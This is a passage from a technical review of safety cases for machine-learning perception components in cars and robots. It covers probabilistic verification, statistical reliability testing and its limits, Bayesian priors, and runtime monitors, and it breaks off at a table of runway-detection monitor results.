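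φ is also stricter than safety requires. For example, Inception-v3 missed a car less than 5 metres away, but at that distance the radar makes the network's output irrelevant. Dreossi and colleagues find the errors that matter by simulating the system once with a classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. Only starting conditions that are safe in the first simulation and unsafe in the second need further attention, and φ could be limited to those.

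The collision at 25 mph also depended on the controller. A car at that speed can stop within the radar's 30 metres by braking at just 2.1 metres per second squared, so the simulated controller must have braked later or more gently than that. A controller that braked earlier or harder would have avoided the collision despite the same AlexNet error.

### Allowing for errors in the model

No camera network is free of errors, so a realistic φ has to permit some. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace the perfect detector with one that finds the obstacle with a certain probability, which they know only to within a range. Three of them also worked on the patterns of Kaur and colleagues. Their method has three steps:

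1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example 5 metres wide.
2. For each bin, calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate. If the detector found the obstacle in 90 of 100 images, the 95% interval runs from about 82% to 95%. With many bins, each interval has to be wider so that all of them are likely to be right at once.
3. Widen the interval again, because the detection rate changes within a bin. They fit a smooth curve to all the data and extend each end of the interval by the amount the curve changes across the bin. A change of 4 percentage points would give a range from 78% to 99%.

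A program called a probabilistic model checker then combines these ranges with a model of the car and its brakes. It calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of avoiding a collision across all detection rates in those ranges. In the inference rule, φ now means that the detection rates lie within the ranges, and the conclusion is a minimum probability of safety.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11. They collected 181,000 images from 500 approaches at 6 metres per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres at 20 metres per second to find the true collision rate. The car crashed in 330 runs, which puts the rate between 62% and 70%. The calculated range contained this result for every bin width they tried. An earlier method, which uses the measured detection rates without intervals, never did.

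That is good evidence for the method, although its guarantee holds only if the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the real detection rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this condition largely held in their experiments and leave the theory to future work. Wide bins also give ranges that may be too wide to help anyone decide whether the system is safe.

A bigger concern for a safety case is that the model assumes each detection depends only on the current state, not on earlier detections. Like the stop-sign requirement SR1, it doesn't distinguish misses scattered over many objects from misses concentrated on a few. The experiment could not reveal this problem because the obstacle was always a red Toyota Prius. For mixed traffic, engineers would need separate ranges for different kinds of vehicle, or a model in which one miss makes the next more likely.

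When a network estimates a quantity, such as the car's position, engineers can bound its error with a statistical method called conformal prediction. They record the largest error in each of N runs and sort these values from smallest to largest. The bound for the next run is the value at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted probability that the error exceeds the bound. With 99 runs and α = 5%, that is the 95th smallest value. The bound holds with probability at least 95% if the new run arises in the same way as the recorded ones.

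A single error bound for the whole run is often too loose, because one bad moment determines it. Setting a separate bound for each moment requires many runs. With 100 steps and the simplest correction, each step may use only α = 0.05%, which takes at least 1,999 runs to give a finite bound. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) divide the system's states into regions and give each its own bound. They reason that errors depend on the state, since images blur at high speed and LiDAR rays reflect at particular angles. They then use these bounds in a reachability analysis. On a tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR, this produced much smaller sets of reachable states than bounds that varied with time. The method measures the sensor errors that Ivanov and colleagues had assumed away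 in the hallway. But if someone later installs a glass door, the recorded runs no longer represent the hallway and the bounds may fail.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Verifying a whole control loop that includes a neural network that processes camera images requires a model of the camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that no formula turns the state of a complex scene into an image, and uses a second neural network to generate one image for each state. This makes verification easier but leaves out variation in light or weather.

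In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) add a few physical quantities, such as lighting, to the image generator's inputs. A verification tool can then cover every image that the generator produces over a range of conditions. On an emergency-braking benchmark with grey images and an older generator, the best previous tool had left 38% of the starting conditions unresolved, and their procedure resolved all of them. On the colour version, with their own generator, it resolved over 80%. "Resolved" includes cases where the procedure found a collision, so these figures are not the shares proved safe. The results are still an advance on 2020, when Kaur and colleagues considered camera networks out of reach for this kind of analysis.

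Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the results apply to the real system only as far as the generator is faithful. They trained it on simulated images, so G3 would have to address both how well the generator matches the simulator and how well the simulator matches a real camera. The proof would not cover a reflection missing from both the generated and the simulated images, as in the hallway case.

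### Putting a number on G3

An engineer who wants to use a verified model in a new environment can collect data there and compare it with the model. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, turn this comparison into a probability. Like Cleaveland and colleagues, they divide the states into small tiles and calculate ranges for the perception error rates in each, from which a model checker derives a minimum probability of safety, 1 − β. They then record perception errors in the new environment and calculate, for each tile, how probable it is that the true error rates lie within the model's ranges. They conclude, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. They make this check before deployment, unlike a monitor that checks the model's assumptions during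 operation.

In one test, Peper and colleagues used a simulated agent that has to reach a target whose position it can only estimate. The confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four data sets from the original environment. It was 0.00 in ten environments where they had shifted the estimates, and the agent's success rate in those was between 2.5% and 51%. The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy because it excluded smaller shifts. Peper and colleagues left these out because they could not say for certain whether such shifts belonged inside or outside the model, and an engineer would find such a gradual change harder to notice.

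The confidence figures are also less strict than they appear in the nested statement. They are medians over all the tiles, whereas the mathematical guarantee applies to the most conservative version, which uses the worst tile. The median was chosen because tiles with few recordings would otherwise lower the result. With a median of 0.7, almost half the tiles could have a confidence of zero, and the agent's route might run through them.

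The minimum probability of safety depends heavily on the size of the tiles. When Peper and colleagues reduced the tile width from 1.0 to 0.5, the minimum rose from 0.036 to 0.9998, so a low figure may only mean that the model is too coarse. Smaller tiles need more data and computing time, which limits the method to small problems for now. Their other test was the "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In their version, a network estimates the car's position from noisy images. They report a minimum probability of 0.9991 for two starting points. From one of these, the car starts at top speed and reaches the goal in about four of the 200 steps that the requirement allows.

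## Arguing a failure probability, and how far testing can reach

Every probability of safety calculated from a model of the control loop depends on that model's accuracy. Engineers can avoid this dependence by running the real component on inputs from real use and counting its failures, but the strictest targets require longer runs than anyone can carry out.

### What a run without failures proves

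Suppose a detector misses each stop sign with probability p, independently of the others. It then finds n signs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, engineers can reject every value of p that would have made the run very unlikely. With the usual threshold of 5%, the largest value they can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n.

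| Claim, with 95% confidence | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| At most 1 miss in 20 signs | 59 signs |
| At most 1 miss in 1,000 signs | 2,995 signs |
| At most 1 miss in 10,000 signs | 29,956 signs |
| At most one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A single miss in testing raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so supporting the claim of 1 in 10,000 would then require testing about 47,000 signs.

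The bound applies only to the operational profile the tests were drawn from, meaning the probability of each kind of input in real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. Tests on thirty thousand signs in a desert town are therefore weak evidence of how reliably the component will recognize signs in fog.

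### Targets beyond the reach of testing

The target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for the most critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure for each critical system, and each aircraft has many.

At about the same time, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* what it would take to demonstrate such a figure. They consider a system that has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for one failure to 114 years.

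They also examined the shortcut of recording how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolating the trend. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 after a few repairs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing is feasible for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. This speedup helps little for a network that processes 30 camera frames a second.

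Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit in a different way. They show that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. The chance of it lasting as long again is therefore 50%, so the observer needs to have seen a billion failure-free hours to give it an even chance of surviving a billion more.

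Other authors often cite this work for a fixed limit on the failure probability that testing can demonstrate, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say they never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do. Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. With such tests, the main doubt is about the test equipment and the "oracle", the mechanism that decides whether each answer was right. If there is a 1% chance that a simulator hides the failures that matter, no number of simulated tests can raise confidence above 99%.

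According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, yet recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, and warns that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk in such cases.

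For cars, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* estimates that demonstrating reliability on deaths and injuries takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The 3/n rule gives the lower end of that range. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so showing that a car matches them takes 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need 14 years to drive that far. Showing that a car is 20% safer takes about 7 billion miles, over which it would have 56 fatal crashes compared with 70 for human drivers, and the same test cars would need 320 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before release. A large commercial fleet can collect the miles after release, but the public is exposed to the risk in the meantime.

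### What counts as one test

At 30 frames a second, a camera records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes. A drive that short would not be convincing evidence that a detector fails only once in 10,000 times, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. At about 160 frames per stop sign, 30,000 frames would show only 188 signs, even with no gaps between them. If the detector either finds a sign in every frame or misses it in every frame, then n is 188 and the upper bound on p is 1.6%, which is 160 times the bound calculated from 30,000 frames.

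In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues deal with this by counting only the frame in which an object first becomes large enough to recognise. That removes most of the duplication. Different signs can still share a cause of failure, such as a low sun on one afternoon, so the test drives also need to cover many roads and days.

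The count of failure-free tests must restart with each new version of the network. Littlewood and Strigini argued this for ordinary software, where a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, and only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. The argument is stronger for a neural network because a programmer can confine a repair to a few lines, whereas retraining may change every parameter, so the new version may miss signs that the old one always detected.

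The old recordings may still be useful, because engineers can replay them through the new detector overnight, as long as the developers haven't used them for training or for choosing between candidates. Replay doesn't work for testing the whole car, because with a different detector the car would have braked at different moments and the camera would have recorded different scenes.

### Starting from a prior belief

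In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one contributor objects to Kalra and Paddock on the grounds that nobody builds a car and only then wonders whether it is safe. Developers take many precautions, so the contributor thinks the realistic question is how much driving the car adds to the confidence they could justify beforehand. The contributor still considers simple calculations under ideal conditions useful, because they expose claims of great safety that rest on far too little evidence.

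*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a safety case pattern. Its top claim, G1, is that the network is sufficiently safe. A subclaim, G2, is that the probability of failure on a demand, such as one camera image, is below a required value. G3, which covers properties such as interpretability, remains undeveloped. Two kinds of evidence support G2: beliefs that the assessor can justify from the network's development, and results from operation.

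Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method for conventional software. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify so much detail, and the details they invent may make the result too optimistic. The conservative method needs only one or two statements, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000". It then uses the complete set of beliefs that is consistent with these statements and least favourable to the claim.

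Suppose an assessor holds that 90% belief and wants to be 95% sure that the network fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The least favourable beliefs are:

- a probability of 90% that the failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst value that the statement allows;
- a probability of 10% that it is just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but the failures are as hard as possible to detect.

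After n demands without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 830 demands. The 3/n rule requires 2,995, although its "95% confidence" has a somewhat different meaning. Most of the saving comes from the strength of the initial belief:

| Initial belief that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Demands without failure needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
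|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 90% | 830 |

An assessor who claims 90% initial confidence but has grounds for only 50% should be just 68% sure after the 830 demands. The initial belief must also be about a lower failure probability than the final claim. If the assessor were initially 90% sure only that the failure probability was no worse than 1 in 1,000, the least favourable beliefs would put that 90% at exactly 1 in 1,000 and the other 10% slightly above it, and no amount of testing could distinguish the two.

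The method is therefore conservative only in how it fills in what the assessor left unspecified. It does not correct an initial statement that is too confident.

### Whether anyone can justify the prior

Zhao and colleagues use robustness proofs to illustrate one source for that statement. Suppose the inputs lie along a line, and a tool has proved that the network's answer is constant within each of several intervals that together cover 90% of the line. If all inputs are equally likely and the answers in those intervals are right, the failure probability is at most 10%. The assessor then reduces confidence in this bound to allow for doubts, such as whether the tool works correctly or whether all the inputs in an interval should get the same answer.

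The example shows that proofs are far from supplying a useful prior. To support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, they would have to cover 99.99% of the inputs the network receives in use. For camera images, they cover only tiny regions around individual pictures.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest basing a prior on the quality of development. They divide the network's error into three parts: one that no classifier could avoid, because people disagree about the right label, one due to the network's design, and one due to its training. Good development aims to reduce the design and training errors to zero, and an assessor might have some confidence that it succeeded. They acknowledge that linking particular development activities to these errors is an open problem. Developers of a network that processes camera images expect some avoidable errors to remain, so even modest confidence that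 there are none is hard to defend.

A developer's track record doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula in which an observer who knows only that a process succeeded in all n attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). To assign a 90% probability to a new network meeting the target of 1 in 10,000, the observer would therefore need to know that eight earlier networks all met it. Establishing that by testing would take about 30,000 demands for each network, or 240,000 in total, and would reduce the testing needed for the ninth by about 2,200 demands.

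Zhao and colleagues reply that every decision based on a safety case involves a judgement of confidence, whether or not anyone states it. They recommend structured methods for eliciting expert opinion, and statistics on how often verification tools make mistakes, which yearly competitions between the tools have begun to provide. The reply is fair, and stating a 90% confidence makes it easier to challenge. But the table above shows how much depends on this prior, so a reviewer should ask for the reasons behind it before looking at the test results.

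The method also assumes that demands are independent and that the network and its operational profile stay the same. Zhao and colleagues point to extensions for systems that change. They report that researchers believe dependence between successive demands makes a negligible difference when failures are rare, and they ask for further study. That belief can't be right for neighbouring video frames, as the factor of 160 shows.

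### Where the target comes from

A safety case can sometimes avoid an impossible test by setting a less demanding target for the network and relying on other components for the rest. Dong and colleagues set out how to derive such a target for an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. They write the argument in a notation of claims, arguments and evidence, which serves the same purpose as GSN, and proceed as follows:

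1. They list properties that the mission needs, such as keeping a safe distance from the equipment under inspection.
2. They go through the flows of data in the robot and ask of each what would happen if a value were wrong, missing or late. If the detector misclassifies an object, for example, the robot may navigate erratically or hit a pipeline.
3. They link causes to consequences in chains of events, and join the chains into a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to each accident.
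4. They use the tree to divide the tolerable probability of the accident among the components.

Suppose the robot is allowed to come too close to a pipeline in at most 1 of 100,000 inspections, and half of this allowance is for thruster faults. The other half is for cases in which the detector misclassifies the pipeline and the sonar also fails to warn. If the sonar fails once in 100 times, the detector can be allowed to fail once in 2,000, because 1/2,000 × 1/100 = 1/200,000. Engineers can test the detector against that limit with about 6,000 independent encounters, whereas testing the whole robot would take 300,000 inspections.

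The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose 1% of encounters are difficult, and two sensors each fail in 10% of those and never otherwise. Each sensor then fails once in 1,000 encounters, and multiplication gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. If the sensors fail independently within the difficult encounters, the true joint rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs that separate teams wrote for the same task, and Zhao and colleagues list the allocation of targets between dependent channels as an open challenge. If a car's camera and laser scanner both perform worse in heavy rain, multiplying their failure rates in the fault tree could make the network's target far too lenient.

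The tree also needs a figure at the top. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing the robot with human divers and remote operators, but they give no figure and warn that data on human performance may be lacking. They urge manufacturers and operators to collect this data.

Meeting a target may not be enough to make a risk acceptable. In *Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Adler and colleagues split the safety case near the top into two claims. One is that the component meets a quantitative target, and the other is that its makers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Their example is an automated guided vehicle. If such a vehicle meets its target for detecting people, but an inexpensive change to the training data would halve the misses, only the first claim holds.

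*An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) extends the quantitative argument to the component's whole life cycle and treats training, analysis and test data separately. This separation shows that good training data make a low failure rate more likely, but only the test data measure it. The 3/n rule still determines how much test data the team needs. Much of the remaining evidence fits better under the second claim, which doesn't require converting it into a probability.

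### Adding up the input space cell by cell

Dong and colleagues try to get more out of each test by also using evidence about robustness. Their model has four steps:

1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct answer.
2. Estimate the probability that the next input falls in each cell, by smoothing out the inputs collected so far.
3. Estimate how often the network is wrong in each cell, by trying random inputs from it.
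4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the products.

The overall failure rate is λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ, where Opᵢ is the probability that cell i is used and λᵢ is its failure rate. If four cells account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of use and have failure rates of 0, 0, 1% and 5%, the overall rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.7%. The unweighted average is 1.5%.

They first tried this on a network that sorts points in a square into two classes, where 62,500 cells cover the whole square. Images have far too many cells to list, so a second network compresses each image to 8 or 16 numbers, and the researchers estimate the operational profile from these numbers. They then sample images and test small random changes to each one's pixels. The results include two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). "Adversarial" training uses images altered to fool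 the network.

| Data and network | Error on test data | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

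If the test data come from the operational profile, the error on them is already a direct estimate of the failure probability. Yet the two columns differ by a factor of up to about 100. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimate in the main example to a robust network and present their figure as more informative than the test error, but there are less favourable explanations.

In cells that contain no collected data, nobody knows the correct answer, so the method takes a vote among the network's own answers and treats the majority as correct. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, as a stop-sign detector would if it missed one badly faded sign in every frame, its estimated failure rate there is zero. This would make the overall estimate too low, especially when data are sparse. The table is consistent with this, since the estimate is a tenth of the test error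 for the sparse points and two-thirds of it for the dense ones. Dong and colleagues recognise that the vote is a strong assumption where the network performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label such cells.

The MNIST estimate seems to have a different problem. The method samples from the collected images, where common kinds already appear more often, and then also gives each common image more weight. Suppose 90 of 100 images show clear weather, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and 10 show fog, with a rate of 10%. The correct average is 1.09%. If each clear image also counts nine times as much as a foggy one, the average drops to 0.22%. Without the weights, the average for the ordinary MNIST network was worse than its test error, so the weights must account for the very low estimate. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that building the sample from collected images can introduce bias, and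 recommend checking it.

The upper bounds on these estimates are too tight to reflect any of this. In the main example the bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. It allows for sampling error but not for doubt about the premises. The published bound also fits the formula only if the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the bound should be about 0.9%.

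### Operational profiles and correct answers for images

On CIFAR10, adversarial training nearly doubled the error on ordinary photographs but cut the estimated failure probability by two-thirds, so the two measures favour different networks. The estimate assumes that inputs are spread evenly over each cell, so it is lower for a network that tolerates random changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range in every pixel. Real cameras rarely produce such changes. Dong and colleagues consider an even spread plausible for very similar inputs, which should differ only by noise, but they ask for a justification in each safety case because light and other natural conditions may vary differently.

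The method was applied to the underwater robot in simulation and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of sign. Adversarial training lowered the mean average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85 for the underwater robot and from 0.99 to 0.80 for the wheeled one. The estimated reliability improved for the underwater robot but not for the wheeled robot, whose average precision on one-way signs had dropped from 0.99 to 0.52.

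Estimating an operational profile is harder for images than for a handful of sensor readings. Each of the underwater robot's images has 196,608 values, which the compression reduces to eight. According to Dong and colleagues, the essential features of objects survive and the less important background blurs. But murky water or fog, where a detector is likely to fail, may be visible mainly in the background. A rare condition may not be in the data at all, and the smoothing then gives it a weight that depends on whichever images are similar.

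Dong and colleagues concede that collected data often do not match real use, because developers deliberately balance their training sets. They reply that engineers can reweight the data or add to them with experts' help, and can update the profile during operation. They also note that estimating a profile requires no labels, which makes it practical to collect large amounts of data. These replies are convincing for common conditions, but the weight given to rare ones still depends on expert judgement. A safety case should therefore show how much the total failure probability changes if that weight is ten times higher.

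The premise that every input in a cell has the same correct answer comes from research on standard image sets, where pictures with different labels lie well apart. The distance between the closest such pair depends on how many pictures there are. In Dong and colleagues' examples, it was 0.0040 for the main set of points and 0.0020 for the densest. In real use there may be no gap, because a stop sign can fade gradually until people disagree about whether it is still legible. Dong and colleagues believe that a gap exists in any real application. They would re-estimate it as data arrive, and count a cell as a certain failure if it turns out to contain inputs with different correct answers. That precaution works only for cells with labelled data.

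They checked the method on a medical decision tool with only 11 inputs, where it agreed with a plain test on 100,000 random samples. They doubt that any other method for machine learning achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. A plain test on independent, labelled inputs from real use assumes less, since it needs no cells, compression or vote, but it requires many more labels. A team that uses the cell-based estimate can also run a plain test on the labelled data it has and report both figures. If the figures differ fiftyfold, as they did for MNIST, the team should find out why before putting either in the safety case.

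## Monitoring the component in operation

The claims about the data, the control loop and the failure probability rest on assumptions, and engineers can't show in advance that these will hold for the whole life of a car. AMLAS and the pattern of Wozniak and colleagues therefore also rely on monitoring. Both require a claim that the system or its operators will notice when something goes wrong and respond in time, and recent tests of monitors show that this claim is hard to support.

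### Installing the network in the car

Stage 6 of AMLAS covers the step from a verified model to a working component:

| Claim | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G6.1 | The deployed component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it | G6.2, G6.3 and G6.4 |
| G6.2 | Hardware or software that differs from what the developers assumed does not compromise those requirements | Validation report |
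| G6.3 | Integration testing shows that the deployment is sufficient | G6.5 and G6.6 |
| G6.4 | A process throughout the component's life will acceptably manage violated assumptions | No evidence in the diagram |
| G6.5 | The tests are sufficient to ensure that the assumptions about the target system hold | Test plan |
| G6.6 | The component passes the tests | Test results |

Paterson and colleagues ask engineers to start with a log of deployment assumptions. It records the processor, the sensor type, the software libraries, the expected inputs, and how the engineers will recognise that the component has left the conditions in which it is safe.

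The stop-sign detector runs on the processor its developers expected, but that processor needs a different library. The developers used TensorFlow, and the car runs TensorFlow Lite, a version for small devices whose compiler stores each parameter less precisely. With 8 bits, for example, a parameter can take only 256 values, so if the parameters lie between −1 and 1, rounding can shift each by up to 0.004. The engineers therefore rerun the verification tests on the car's processor.

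Rerunning those tests may not be enough for G6.5. Stored test images bypass the camera and the software that cleans and resizes its frames, so a fault in either would not affect the scores. Any robustness proof from stage 5 applies to the network before rounding, so the rounded network needs a new proof.

G6.4 has the least support. Paterson and colleagues suggest using the assumptions log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. The log can show that every recorded assumption is monitored. But if nobody thought to record the assumption that the lens stays clean, it is missing from both the log and the monitoring. Paterson and colleagues list how to develop monitoring mechanisms among their open questions.

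### Checking the component and reviewing its requirements

In AMLAS, online monitoring checks the component against its safety requirements while it is in use. If the component fails to meet them, the system switches to another component or another mode of operation. Many requirements cannot be checked directly. For example, SR1 requires the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of frames. Calculating that percentage requires knowing where the signs are, but nobody labels the frames during a drive, so an online monitor has to infer failures.

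In offline monitoring, people review whether the requirements are still the right ones. Paterson and colleagues give the example of an AI system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. Deployment revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue on its map, so a doctor who relied on the map might underestimate the extent of the disease. An online monitor that checked only the classification would not have detected this error. The team went back to the hazard analysis in stage 1.

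### The parts of a runtime monitor

Bloomfield and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, provide a template for a sensor that contains a learned component and has a monitor around it. The claim that the whole arrangement is safe rests on claims about the sensor, about "guards" that detect trouble and about the recovery action. A side claim justifies why the three together are enough. The guards are of three types:

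- Environment guards look for unfamiliar or unsuitable inputs. A photocell, for instance, can detect that it is too dark to fly a drone.
- Health guards look for uncertainty in the network. One method slightly alters the most influential parts of an input many times and counts how often the answer stays the same.
- Behaviour guards look for implausible values, such as a stop sign that vanishes for three frames as the car approaches it.

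All three monitors can miss the faded stop sign from earlier examples. The environment guard does not trigger because the weather is fine. The detector misses the sign in every altered copy of the image, so its output looks stable. And because the detector never reported the sign, there is no disappearance to flag.

Most guards produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. After an alarm, the system may use other sensors, slow down, stop or return to its starting point. Bloomfield and colleagues implement these recovery actions in conventional software, so that engineers can argue for their safety in the usual way.

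The alarm also has to come early enough to act on. A car at 15 metres per second needs about 71 metres to react and brake comfortably for a stop sign. If the detector should have found the sign at 80 metres, the monitor must detect the failure within the next 9 metres, or about 0.6 seconds. Braking twice as hard extends this to 2.5 seconds but makes a rear-end collision more likely.

### What remains after the monitor

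If the network fails on a fraction p of demands and the monitor catches a fraction c of those failures, the fraction that remains is

p(1 − c)

Suppose a detector misses 1 stop sign in 1,000, and its monitor catches 90% of the misses but also raises a false alarm at 1% of the signs that the detector finds. Over 100,000 signs, the detector misses 100, and the monitor catches 90 of these. The monitor also raises 999 false alarms, so about 11 in 12 alarms are false. If the fallback succeeds after only 95% of justified alarms, 14.5 misses go unhandled instead of 10.

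False alarms can also cause collisions. Suppose the fallback always works, a missed sign causes a collision 1 time in 50, and a needless stop causes one 1 time in 1,000. The monitor then prevents 1.8 collisions and causes 1. If it raised false alarms at 2% of signs instead of 1%, it would cause 2, and the car would be safer without it.

Engineers have to estimate c, the share of the network's failures that the monitor catches, from actual failures. Showing with 95% confidence that c is at least 90% requires the monitor to catch 29 failures in a row. If the network fails on one sign in 1,000, collecting 29 failures takes about 29,000 signs. Testing the detector and monitor together against the resulting target of 1 in 10,000 takes only slightly more. A monitor can therefore make a car safer without making its safety much easier to demonstrate. Engineers can find failures faster by seeking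 out difficult scenes, but the monitor may catch failures in dense fog more easily than those on a clear day, which would make the estimate of c too high.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many environment guards use out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data. Relying on it in a safety case means assuming that unfamiliar inputs are the ones the network gets wrong. But a sign-detection network may find a sign in snow, which was absent from its training data, and miss another on a sunny day that resembles thousands of training images.

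Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common methods can't reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. These methods take a classifier trained only on familiar classes and measure either how uncertain it is about an input or how far its internal features for that input are from those for the training data. Learning to separate cats from dogs doesn't require a classifier to learn what an aeroplane looks like, so it may confidently label one a cat.

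Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based method would recognise dogs as new. The method's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one, was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They argue that larger models and extra training on unusual images do not remove the underlying problem. Their criticism applies most strongly to detecting new kinds of object, and does not affect a photocell that detects darkness.

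Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs might not predict failures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether monitors could pick out everyday photographs in which the object detector YOLOv8 had missed a person. Three out-of-distribution methods had AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543. A monitor trained on YOLOv8's failures reached 0.929. It compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network.

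The researchers then set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate and looked only at the photographs each monitor accepted. YOLOv8 had found 64.3% of the people in all the photographs. It found 84.5% of the people in the photographs their monitor accepted, but at most 65.5% in those accepted by any of the three out-of-distribution methods. The comparison favours their monitor, because the other methods had no examples of failures to learn from. In rain, snow and fog, the improvement was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor also has to run a second large network, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the effect on response time to future work.

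A small experiment in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite, because a distance-based monitor flagged misclassified images as unfamiliar, including one that was very dark and partly hidden. The results cover only misclassified images, so they don't show whether the monitor would also flag images that the network classifies correctly.

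### Monitors tested on runways and roads

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted range. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation and similar properties with those of the training images. The third compares values inside the network with those from correct detections. Without a monitor, the network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images.

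| Monitor | Share of errors caught (c) | Share of all images rejected | Errors remaining, p(1 − c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20.5% | 15.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19.1% | 16.1% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| All three | 48% | 40.8% | 10.5% |

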